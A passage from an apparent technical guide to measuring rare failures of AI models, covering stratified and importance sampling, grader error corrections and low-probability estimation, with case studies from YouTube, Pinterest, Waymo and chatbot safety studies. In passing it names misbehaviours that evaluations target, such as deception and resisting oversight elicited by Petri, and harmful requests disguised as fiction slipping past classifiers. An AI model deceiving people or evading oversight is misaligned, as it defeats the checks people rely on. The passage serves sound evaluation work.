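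One result suggests that the choice of test may hardly matter. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts and ranked the models by how often a judge found any problem. They compared this ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to draw out serious misbehaviour such as deception or resisting oversight. For the 11 models tested both ways, the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

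Perhaps models that behave well in everyday conversations also behave well when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary failures such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals. In that case, the agreement provides little evidence about severe failures. They don't know which explanation is right. Comparing the rankings on Petri's most serious failures alone would be a better test than comparing overall scores.

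## Sampling risky inputs more heavily and weighting the results back

When test cases are drawn at random from real traffic, almost all of them are routine. An evaluator can instead test risky inputs far more often than users send them, then weight the results so that each kind of input counts in proportion to its real share of traffic. Pollsters do something similar when they interview extra people from a small group and then give each of them less weight.

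### Dividing a test budget between strata

The evaluator first sorts inputs into strata, such as routine messages and crisis messages. Let Wₕ be the share of traffic in stratum h, sₕ the severity of a failure there and fₕ the model's failure rate. If the evaluator tests nₕ randomly chosen cases from the stratum and a share f̂ₕ of them fail, the estimated risk is

**R̂ = Σ Wₕ · sₕ · f̂ₕ**

The estimate is correct on average however the evaluator divides the cases between strata, because Wₕ comes from traffic data and not from the test. The division does affect the precision. An observed failure rate has variance fₕ(1 − fₕ)/nₕ, so

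**Var(R̂) = Σ Wₕ² · sₕ² · fₕ(1 − fₕ) / nₕ**

Write aₕ for Wₕsₕ√(fₕ(1 − fₕ)). Adding one case to a stratum lowers the variance by about aₕ²/nₕ². If that gain is larger in one stratum than in another, moving a case there improves the estimate. No move helps once aₕ/nₕ is the same everywhere, so the best allocation is

**nₕ proportional to Wₕ · sₕ · √(fₕ(1 − fₕ))**

This is a version of Neyman allocation. A stratum gets more cases if it is common, its failures do more harm, or its outcomes are harder to predict. The formula treats severity as constant within a stratum. If severity varies, the standard deviation of the harm per case replaces sₕ√(fₕ(1 − fₕ)).

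Model B from the earlier example fails on 1% of routine inputs and 20% of the rare crisis inputs. Suppose the evaluator can run 1,000 test cases. The true risk is 1.01.

| Allocation | Routine cases | Crisis cases | Standard error of the estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to traffic | 999 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Half and half | 500 | 500 | 0.090 |
| Best | 47 | 953 | 0.066 |

With one crisis case, the estimate is about 0.01 if the model handles that case well and about 5.01 if it doesn't, and both figures are useless. The best allocation puts 95% of the cases in a stratum that makes up 0.1% of traffic, and direct sampling would need about 1.1 million cases to match its precision. An even split does nearly as well, so most of the improvement comes from having a few hundred crisis cases.

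The best allocation depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator who wanted only model B's overall failure rate would leave severity out of the formula, which would then assign four of the 1,000 cases to the crisis stratum.

The method requires an accurate value of the traffic share Wₕ and a random sample of real crisis messages, both from the traffic data. Any error in Wₕ carries over to the estimate, and more test cases won't remove it. Measuring a share of 0.1% to within about 10% means classifying about 100,000 messages. If the evaluator picks unusually hard crisis messages instead of sampling at random, f̂ₕ will be too high for the stratum, and weighting won't correct it.

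### When the failure rates are unknown

The best allocation depends on each stratum's failure rate, fₕ, which the test is meant to measure. The usual solution is to run a pilot on a few dozen cases in each stratum, estimate the failure rates, and use those estimates to allocate the rest of the budget.

A small pilot can miss all the failures in a stratum. In a pilot with 50 routine cases, model B would make no mistakes 60% of the time, and the formula would then assign no further cases to the routine stratum. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, avoid this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to each stratum's pilot results. If model B's pilot found no failures in 50 routine cases and ten in 50 crisis cases, the formula would use the adjusted results to assign about 6% of the remaining cases to the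 routine stratum, close to the ideal 5%.

Reusing the pilot results in the final estimate can bias it. If the pilot happens to find too few failures in a stratum, the evaluator assigns few further cases there, so the low count keeps a large weight. If the pilot finds too many, the stratum gets more cases, which dilute the error. When failures are rare, the errors therefore don't cancel, and the estimate is too low on average.

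*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 19 question-answering systems. People had already judged whether the cited evidence supported each of 1,000 answers per system, so the researchers could simulate collecting 250 of those judgements and compare the estimate with the true figure. When they used a pilot to allocate the remaining labels and then pooled both sets, the bias reached 1.8 percentage points. Intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the system.

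The simplest remedy is to use the pilot only for allocation and leave its results out of the estimate. For model B, using 100 of the 1,000 cases this way would raise the standard error only from 0.066 to 0.070.

An automatic grader's scores can also be used to predict where the outcomes vary, without a pilot. Liu and colleagues divided the answers into ten strata by an automatic score and compared allocating labels by predicted variation with allocating them in proportion to stratum size. Using the predictions lowered the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, but the effect ranged from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the grader put the probability of being supported close to 1 for every answer in the top stratum, so the formula cut that stratum from 25 labels to five, although people had judged only 77% of those answers to be supported.

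Grader-based allocation gave better estimates for most systems, but it didn't rank them better. With 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system as the best in 14.2% of simulations, compared with 10.1% for proportional allocation. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with score-based strata and proportional allocation.

That advice suits their data, in which every error counts equally, but it would be a poor choice for model B, where proportional allocation would sample only one crisis case. A compromise is to allocate cases in proportion to Wₕsₕ, which uses frequency and severity but doesn't require guessing failure rates. In the example, this puts 83% of the cases in the crisis stratum and gives a standard error of 0.070, almost as low as the best allocation gives, without a pilot.

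### Importance weights for a continuous score

Often the evaluator has no neat groups, only a risk score for each case from a classifier. The same idea then works case by case. Let pᵢ be the share of traffic that case i represents and hᵢ the harm observed when the model responds to it, which is zero if the response is fine. The evaluator draws n cases, choosing case i with probability qᵢ at each draw, and multiplies each result by the importance weight pᵢ/qᵢ:

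**R̂ = (1/n) · Σ hᵢ · pᵢ/qᵢ**

A case that the evaluator samples 100 times more often than it naturally occurs therefore counts for a hundredth as much. To see that the estimate is right on average, consider a single draw. It picks case i with probability qᵢ and then contributes hᵢpᵢ/qᵢ, so its expected value is

Σ qᵢ · hᵢ · pᵢ/qᵢ = Σ pᵢ · hᵢ = R

The qᵢ cancels, so the estimate is unbiased even if the score is inaccurate, as long as qᵢ is above zero for every case that could cause harm.

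A good score makes the estimate more precise. *Estimating the prevalence of rare events* (Liu, 2019) shows that the best choice for yes-or-no outcomes is to sample each case in proportion to pᵢ times the square root of its estimated chance of being a violation. Including severity gives pᵢsᵢ√fᵢ, which for rare failures is nearly the same as the rule for strata. Because of the square root, a case with a one in 100 chance of failure should be sampled only ten times as heavily as an equally common and severe case with a one in 10,000 chance. Sampling it 100 times as heavily would leave too few low-risk cases, each with too large a weight.

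The formula for R̂ is a Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which applies when the same case can be drawn more than once. If each case can be drawn only once, evaluators use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator instead. It estimates total harm by summing hᵢ/πᵢ over the sampled cases, where πᵢ is the probability that case i is in the sample. For example, if a sampled case had a one in 50 chance of inclusion, its harm is multiplied by 50. Case i contributes hᵢ/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is hᵢ.

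The self-driving car company Waymo uses this estimator for rare driving events, as Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*. Waymo picks stretches of recorded driving to replay in a simulator with new software, then picks some of the suspicious results for people to review. Machine-learning models set the probability of selection at both steps. If a stretch had a one in ten chance of simulation and then a one in two chance of review, a confirmed event in it counts as 20 events.

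Chen and colleagues estimate separate rates for different levels of severity, such as traffic delays of under one minute, one to five minutes and longer. They point out that some ways of calculating confidence intervals give absurd results, such as setting the lower limit for delays over five minutes above the lower limit for all delays over one minute, which their method rules out.

### Uses in content moderation

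By 2019, YouTube was using importance weights to estimate how much of its content broke each of its rules. Liu explains that uniform samples often contained no videos with the rarer violations. Sampling by classifier score more than tripled the number of violating videos that reviewers saw and narrowed the confidence intervals by more than 30%. Tripling that number would have narrowed the intervals by 42% if every violating video had carried the same weight, so uneven weights can reduce the gain.

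YouTube also adjusted for chance variation in the mix of scores. If a stratum is expected to supply 100 videos but happens to supply 90, the estimator divides the violations found there by 90 instead of 100. This adjustment also helps when reviewers haven't finished, because they tend to check the highest-scoring videos first, so the missing reviews are mostly of low-scoring ones.

Pinterest now produces such estimates every day. Its system, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, samples posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score. A language model labels the sample, and people check some of its decisions. In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times the share in a sample based on views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can usually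 detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's rate.

Labelling by language model costs about 95% less than human review, which makes the daily schedule affordable. Pinterest keeps the violation rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare violations are. Its engineers warn that when a rate is very low, a few posts with large weights can noticeably move that day's estimate.

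The EU's Digital Services Act creates another use for stratified sampling. It requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues showed why the definition matters by running a crude keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly, compared with 94% for a filter that removed nothing, but it caught only 33% of the toxic ones.

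They argue that platforms should report precision, the share of removals that were correct, together with recall, the share of violating content that the system caught:

**recall = violations removed / (violations removed + violations missed)**

Missed violations are hard to count because they are scattered among everything the platform left up. If one visible comment in 1,000 breaks the rules, estimating that rate to within 20% requires labeling about 96,000 randomly chosen comments.

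To reduce the number of labels needed, Wei and colleagues used a classifier to sort visible comments into strata, then sampled from each. On the news comments, the best version of this method needed about half as many labels as random sampling. They then estimated how well moderators on six Reddit forums caught personal attacks, using 400 labels per forum. Stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision.

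Recall was at most 10% on the politics forum and 84% on the legal advice forum. These are upper limits because the researchers couldn't read the removed comments and counted every removal as a personal attack. The savings on Reddit were modest, probably because personal attacks weren't very rare (1.5% to 7% of visible comments) and the classifier had been trained on a different forum. A platform with a better classifier and a rarer violation should save more.

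### When the score misses harmful cases

All of these methods work badly if much of the harm comes from cases with low risk scores, such as dangerous requests disguised as fiction. Suppose a classifier flags 2,000 of a million messages, and half of the flagged messages are harmful. It misses another 1,000 harmful messages among the remaining 998,000, so the true total is 2,000 harmful messages.

An evaluator with time for 1,000 reviews spends 900 on flagged messages and 100 on unflagged ones. Each unflagged message in the sample represents 9,980 messages. In 90% of such samples, none of the 100 unflagged messages is harmful, and the evaluator estimates about 1,000 harmful messages in total, half the true number, with a 95% interval of roughly 950 to 1,050. In most of the remaining samples, one of the 100 is harmful and the estimate is about 11,000. The estimate is unbiased because these errors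 average out over many samples, but the evaluator has only one.

| Flagged messages reviewed | Unflagged messages reviewed | Harmful messages found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 100 | 450 | 3,160 |
| 500 | 500 | 250 | 1,410 |
| 31 (best allocation) | 969 | 16 | 1,030 |
| 2 (uniform sample) | 998 | 2 | 1,410 |

The first design finds 225 times as many harmful messages as a uniform sample, but its estimate of the total is less than half as precise. Almost all the uncertainty is about the unflagged messages, so the best allocation for estimating the total assigns 97% of the reviews to them. Reviewing flagged messages is still the better way to find examples to study. If flagged messages are much more severe, as in the example of model B, the best allocation gives them a larger share of the reviews.

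The falsely narrow interval in the first design is a common problem. In a simulation with 1,000 samples, Liu found that when the low-risk stratum contained no violations, the calculated standard error was 40% too small on average. The usual normal approximation gave unreliable intervals until the sample size reached about 100,000. YouTube had better results with an adjusted interval that adds a few imaginary violations and non-violations to each stratum.

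Weighting can't account for harmful cases that had no chance of being selected. An evaluator who estimates risk from past samples may accidentally exclude such cases by finding no violations among low-scoring videos, setting their risk to zero and no longer sampling them. Later samples then can't correct the mistake. Waymo's calculation similarly assumes that automatic screening of the simulations catches every true event. Chen and colleagues note that this assumption would be unnecessary if unflagged simulations also had some chance of human review.

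The strata also change over time. People who post forbidden videos may learn what the classifier misses, which moves violations into the low-risk strata, and retraining the classifier moves videos between strata. Liu therefore suggests using only a few broad strata and giving recent data more weight.

If the sampling probabilities are up to date, drift mostly makes the estimate less precise, but out-of-date traffic shares make it wrong. If crisis messages rose from 0.1% to 0.15% of traffic, model B's risk would rise from 1.01 to 1.51, but an evaluator using last month's shares would still report 1.01.

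Sampling with a poor score can be less efficient than sampling at random. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, tested several sampling methods on six classifiers. On handwritten digits, importance weighting made 100 labels as useful as about 780 random ones. On a breast cancer dataset, it made 50 labels only as useful as about 46 random ones, though a loss that small could be chance. Dividing the cancer cases into strata and using the weights within each made the 50 labels as useful as about 82. The combination usually did better than either method alone, but on three of the six datasets, weighting without strata did better at the larger of two sample sizes.

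Results for language models are also mixed. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used one model's predictions to choose which test questions to label when evaluating another. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, such as deciding whether a review is positive, this typically reduced the estimation error by 32%. They traced the method's poor performance in one setting to wrong labels in the dataset. The guiding model's predictions can make a mislabelled question look easy, so it is rarely drawn but gets a large weight when it is.

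The weights may not help at all when models write out their answers in full. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted Berrada and colleagues' method to such tasks and found it did no better than uniform sampling on four benchmarks. The guiding model was too often confident about questions that were hard for the tested model.

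They had more success with five strata based on how much the guiding model's answers varied over ten tries, which lowered the squared error by up to 28%. Their allocation includes a large constant to avoid neglecting any stratum, so they never sample one stratum at more than about 1.7 times the rate of another, apart from rounding. That limits the harm from a wrong guess, but also the gain when failures are very rare.

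### Checking the weights and keeping a uniform sample

A quick check on uneven weights is the effective sample size:

**ESS = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²**

where wᵢ is the weight of case i. If all the weights are equal, it is the number of cases. If a few are much larger than the rest, it is close to the number of those few. In the design with 900 flagged and 100 unflagged messages, the effective sample size is about 100, a clear warning that 900 of the reviews contribute little to an estimate for all messages. Pinterest shows this number on its dashboards next to each estimate.

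A low effective sample size isn't always bad. The best allocation for model B has an effective sample size of only 47 out of 1,000, because its 47 routine cases represent 99.9% of traffic. Having so few routine cases would make an estimate of something like average message length less precise, but nearly all of model B's risk comes from the other 953 cases.

For risk, the same formula is more useful when applied to the weighted harm of each observed failure, wᵢhᵢ. The result is about 190 for model B's best allocation, which is close to the number of failures the test would find. In the classifier example, a sample with 450 harmful flagged messages and one harmful unflagged message scores about 1.2, because the unflagged message accounts for most of the estimate. If the sample contained no harmful unflagged messages, the score would be 450, which would look reassuring. The check can show that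 an estimate depends on a few cases, but not that the sample missed harmful cases.

Protection against missed cases has to come from the sample itself. The evaluator can reserve a share λ of the budget for cases drawn at their natural frequency and choose only the rest by score. The sampling probability becomes

**qᵢ = λ · pᵢ + (1 − λ) · q̂ᵢ**

where q̂ᵢ is the probability based on the score. Since qᵢ is at least λpᵢ, no importance weight pᵢ/qᵢ can exceed 1/λ. If λ is 0.1, no case counts for more than ten times what it would in a uniform sample. Statisticians call this defensive importance sampling, and Liu suggests a value of λ between 0.1 and 0.5.

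For model B, setting aside a tenth of the best allocation as a safeguard raises the standard error only from 0.066 to 0.069. The reserved cases also give a second estimate that doesn't depend on the score, and reading them may reveal kinds of failure that the classifier wasn't built to find.

A reserved sample also has limits. Even if 1,000 reserved cases contain no failures, by the rule of three a million messages could still contain 3,000 failures that the score missed.

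### Weighting by frequency, severity or worst stratum

An evaluator can combine the failure rates for each stratum in several ways. The table compares models A and B using three of them. The last column shows how many of 1,000 test cases should be crisis inputs when testing model B.

| Question | Calculation | Model A | Model B | Crisis cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often does the model fail? | Σ Wₕfₕ | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4 |
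| How much harm does it do per input? | Σ Wₕsₕfₕ | 0.12 | 1.01 | 953 |
| How often does it fail on its worst kind of input? | Largest fₕ | 2% | 20% | About 500 |

Weighting failures by frequency alone measures the typical user's experience and favours model B. Weighting them by severity as well gives the expected harm, which is what matters when comparing two models for the same deployment. Some benchmarks weight by severity but ignore frequency. Their scores measure the harm a model would do if every kind of input were equally common, so a severe failure on a request that nobody sends could decide the result.

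A worst-stratum score uses neither frequency nor severity. It suits cases where the evaluator doesn't know the future input distribution or where attackers can change it. Someone who discovers that model B fails on a fifth of crisis-style inputs can send thousands of them, making the inputs' earlier 0.1% share irrelevant. The score can also reveal that a model works badly for a small group of users, such as speakers of a less common language, whose results would barely affect an average. The figure of 500 crisis cases in the table is based on the assumption that the evaluator doesn't know beforehand which stratum is worse.

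The score depends heavily on how the evaluator draws the strata. Splitting a stratum can raise the largest true failure rate but never lower it, and with very fine strata, the worst stratum may be a single odd prompt. Failures in the worst stratum may also be harmless, as when a model fails most often on requests for rhyming recipes. One solution is to set a separate limit for each stratum, with stricter limits where failures do more harm.

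Chance also makes the worst stratum look worse than it is. Suppose a model fails on 5% of inputs in each of 20 strata, and the evaluator tests 50 cases in each. More often than not, at least one stratum will have an observed failure rate of 12% or more. Before acting on such a result, the evaluator should retest that stratum with fresh cases.

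## How labelling errors distort estimates of rare events

Replay and weighted sampling both rely on a grader, and graders make mistakes. A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless responses that it does not flag. When failures are rare, specificity matters more, because nearly every response is harmless and the grader could wrongly flag any of them.

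### Why most flags are false

Suppose a model fails on 1 in 10,000 responses, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. A million responses contain 100 failures, of which the grader flags 90. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless responses, or about 1,000. The apparent rate (the share of responses flagged) is therefore about 1,090 per million, which is about 11 times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flags are correct.

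The same grader would work well for a common failure:

| True failure rate | Apparent rate per 10,000 | Apparent rate / true rate | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 909 | 0.9 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 19 | 1.9 | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10.9 | 11 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10.1 | 101 | 0.9% |

In the last two rows, the apparent rate mostly measures the grader's mistakes. If a developer cut the model's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, the apparent rate would fall by only 7%. As with the keyword filter for news comments, overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. This grader is right 99.9% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time.

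OpenAI describes its search for mental-health emergencies in ChatGPT as a trade-off between precision and recall (another name for sensitivity). It compares the search to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Its estimate for psychosis and mania is equally low, at 0.01% of messages. If this is the raw share of messages flagged, a false-flag rate of 1 in 20,000 would mean that half the flags were wrong.

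Precision can be poor even for less rare events. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates AI tools that look for fabricated citations in academic papers. If 2% of citations are fabricated, about 16% of those Gemini 2.5 Pro flags would be fabricated, compared with about 4% for GPT-5.1. *HALLMARK* recommends tools with few false alarms when reviewers have little time, and tools with high recall when missing a fabrication would have serious consequences or people will check the flags anyway.

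### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the evaluator knows the grader's error rates, a little algebra recovers the true rate. Let θ be the true failure rate, a the apparent rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Flags come from real failures and from harmless responses, so

a = θ · Se + (1 − θ) · (1 − Sp) = θ · (Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp)

Solving for θ gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

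**θ = (a + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

In the example, this is (0.0010899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0000899 / 0.899 = 0.0001, which is the true rate.

But the numerator is a small difference between two larger numbers. An evaluator who believed the specificity was 99.89% instead of 99.9% would get −0.0000101 / 0.8989, or about minus 11 failures per million. Believing it was 99.91% would give 211 per million, about twice the true figure. Errors in sensitivity matter much less. Using 80% instead of 90% would give 113 per million.

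Measuring specificity that precisely takes a very large number of human labels. Among 100,000 responses that people had confirmed were harmless, the grader would wrongly flag about 100 on average. About one time in five, it would flag 109 or more by chance, which is enough to make the corrected rate negative.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to model graders and give its approximate variance:

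Var(θ̂) = [a(1 − a)/n + (1 − θ)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of responses with only a grader's label, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful responses that people have also labelled. When failures are rare, the factor θ² makes the sensitivity term almost zero, so the main problem is estimating specificity. In the example, reducing the standard error to 20% of the true rate would take about 3.1 million human-labelled harmless responses, even with unlimited grader labels. People could reach the same precision by labelling only 250,000 random responses and counting the failures.

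Lee and colleagues found that a corrected grader has the greatest advantage over human labelling alone when the true rate is near 50%. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, none of the seven graders they tested beat human labelling at equal labelling cost, though one did on an easier benchmark.

Impossible estimates also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a grader that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate rested on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether items from different peer reviews were similar, and set negative corrected rates to zero. In its calibration data, the grader wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs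 as similar, so any apparent rate below 3.2% became zero. When a rate is set to zero this way, the event may still occur at a rate too low to distinguish from zero with that grader.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method uses human labels to measure the grader's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. In prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, the evaluator has the grader label a large set of responses and has people label a small random sample as well. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a harmless response, the estimate is

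**θ̂ = grader's average on the large set − average of (grader's label − human label) on the small set**

The second term removes the grader's bias, so the estimate is right on average however bad the grader is. But a small sample may contain hardly any of the grader's mistakes. If people label 1,000 random responses in the running example, their labels will differ from the grader's about once on average. If the labels never differ, which happens 36% of the time, the estimate stays at 10.9 failures per 10,000. One false flag in the sample lowers it to 0.9, and two lower it to −9.1.

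A refinement called PPI++ gives a poor grader less weight. By the variance formulas in Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the best weight here is about 0.08, and the grader makes 1,000 human labels as useful as about 1,080 without it. This gain is very small, but the method can save many labels when failures are common or the grader rarely raises false alarms.

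The formulas also assume that people label a random sample of the same responses. Evaluators often build a calibration set with many failures to study the grader's mistakes. If half the responses in that set were failures, the grader's missed failures would far outnumber its false alarms, and prediction-powered inference would raise the estimate to about 5%, roughly 500 times the true rate. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias if the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set and the responses being evaluated.

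That condition may not hold either. The harmless responses in a difficult test set often resemble harmful ones, such as a factual answer about overdoses, which a grader is more likely to flag than a cooking recipe. Using a specificity of 95% measured on such responses to correct the rate for ordinary traffic would give about −6%.

Newer versions of the method let evaluators choose which responses people label. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes sampling by stratum or by the grader's uncertainty, with weights that correct for the uneven selection. However, most uses of the method in AI evaluation still assume a sampling plan fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026).

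### Reviewing flagged cases

For rare failures, having people review the flagged responses is usually more efficient. In the running example, they would review about 1,090 responses and confirm 90 failures. That count is close to the true total of 100, and the review takes less than 1% of the labels needed to count failures in a random sample.

This second stage removes false flags but can't find failures that the grader missed. The reviewers would also confirm 90 failures if there were 900 and the grader caught only a tenth of them. To tell these situations apart, someone has to check a random sample of unflagged responses too.

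*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) studied AI agents' posts that reveal details about their owners. Reviewers checked 361 posts that the grader had not flagged and found 6 disclosures, or 1.7%. The paper calls this the false negative rate, but it is the share of unflagged posts that contain a disclosure, not the share of disclosures that the grader missed. At that rate, 100,000 unflagged posts would include about 1,700 missed disclosures. If the grader had correctly flagged 1,000 others, its sensitivity would be 37%.

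Sometimes there are no flags to review. In *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), an automated check passed all 100 test conversations with a food-ordering agent, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't correct for these misses, because a check that never flags anything has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%, which makes the formula 0/0.

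The grader wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Most concerned order confirmation or the contents of the cart, but the scoring form had no category for these, so the grader nearly always recorded them under "brand voice". The pass-or-fail check didn't use the grader's scores. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the missed defects more to the system's design than to limits in the grader's ability to recognise them.

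In the study of disempowerment in Claude conversations, the small model's screening kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The larger model never saw the rest, which could lower the estimates, while false flags could raise them. The larger model rated about 1,140 of the 110,233 screened conversations as severe reality distortion. If it wrongly gave that rating to one screened conversation in 200, nearly half of the 1,140 would be false flags. Sharma and colleagues checked its ratings on 50 conversations. At that error rate, a random sample of that size would contain no such error 78% of the time.

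### When clinicians disagree

All of these methods treat the human label as correct. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses for OpenAI and agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls "fair" reliability. If every response had one correct label, and the clinicians made independent errors and were equally likely to mislabel desirable and undesirable responses, each would be wrong 13% to 18% of the time. With an error rate of 15%, a clinician would judge 21% of responses undesirable if 9% actually were. These were difficult conversations, and clinicians would probably agree more about routine ones.

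Clearer instructions may make labels more consistent. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 specific items. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.77 out of 1, and a model grader's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. The clinicians had trained together and all worked for Spring Health, the company that developed the test. Their agreement shows that they applied the rules consistently, but it doesn't show that the rules identify the responses that harm people.

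Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, found much less agreement. Three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses about mental health on eight factors, and the reliability of their ratings ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, one put safety first, another stressed keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. More raters would average out careless mistakes, but they wouldn't settle which of these approaches is right. An evaluator could report the failure rate under each approach to show whether the choice changes the conclusion.

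### Comparing two models with the same grader

Evaluators sometimes accept a biased grader because they only want to know which of two models is safer. If its sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models, the false-flag term cancels:

**difference in apparent rates = (Se + Sp − 1) × difference in true rates**

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) use this result in *Balanced Accuracy* to argue for choosing the grader with the highest Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. A higher J preserves more of the true difference, but when failures are rare, the noise from false flags also matters. In one of their examples, grader A has 76% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and grader B has 57% and 92%. A has the higher J, but for very rare failures B would need about 12% fewer responses to detect the same difference.

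Suppose one model fails on 1 in 10,000 responses and another on 2 in 10,000. With the grader from the running example, their apparent rates are 10.9 and 11.8 per 10,000. The ranking is correct, but the second model's failure rate appears only 8% higher when it is actually twice as high. If the grader's specificity were 0.02 percentage points higher, at 99.92%, for the second model's responses, perhaps because their style is easier to judge, that model's apparent rate would be 9.8 per 10,000 and it would look safer than the first.

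Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader reversed the ranking of two models on real data, although the measure was accuracy rather than rare failures. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the grader's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. The grader's J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with the same error rates for both models widened the false gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. PPI++, using separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the difference between the two J values, with confidence intervals.

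An uncorrected rate can still show trends over time if the grader's error rates stay constant. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Pinterest's engineers describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as optional. In daily use they leave the rate uncorrected and track the grader's error rates against human labels instead. With an uncorrected rate, a small change in specificity could look like a change in the amount of harmful content.

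Using the same grader before and after a release can also make forecasts look more accurate than they are. Williams and colleagues did this, and note that their graders may be imperfect. Suppose the forecast is 1 real failure per 100,000 responses, the actual rate is 5, and the grader adds 10 false flags per 100,000 each time. The forecast would then be 11 and the measured rate 15, so the forecast would appear to be off by a factor of 1.4 instead of 5.

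## Estimating failure probabilities too small to sample directly

Even with a perfect grader, measuring a failure rate of one in a billion to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion responses. Several recent methods are designed to estimate such probabilities from thousands of samples.

These methods estimate two different quantities. The first is how often inputs from a stated distribution trigger a behaviour in a model that always gives the same response to the same input. In the risk formula, this is the sum of frequency times failure rate over the inputs. The second is the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled response to a fixed prompt shows the behaviour. This is the failure rate f(x) for a single input x.

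### How often random inputs trigger a behaviour

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, posed the input-distribution problem for language models and called it low-probability estimation. The task was to estimate how often a model's next token (a word or piece of a word) would be a particular target, given random inputs from a known distribution. The experiments used three very small models, with one, two and four layers, that always chose the most likely next token. The inputs were strings of random tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters, Spanish words and fragments of Python code.

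Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each distribution to measure the true token probabilities. They then picked up to 256 target tokens per distribution with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to about 65,000 model runs, in which direct sampling would produce even the most common target only 0.66 times on average.

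Importance sampling draws inputs that are more likely to produce the target output, then corrects for this with importance weights. One version changes the probability of each input token separately. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, replacing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that have an effect only in combination.

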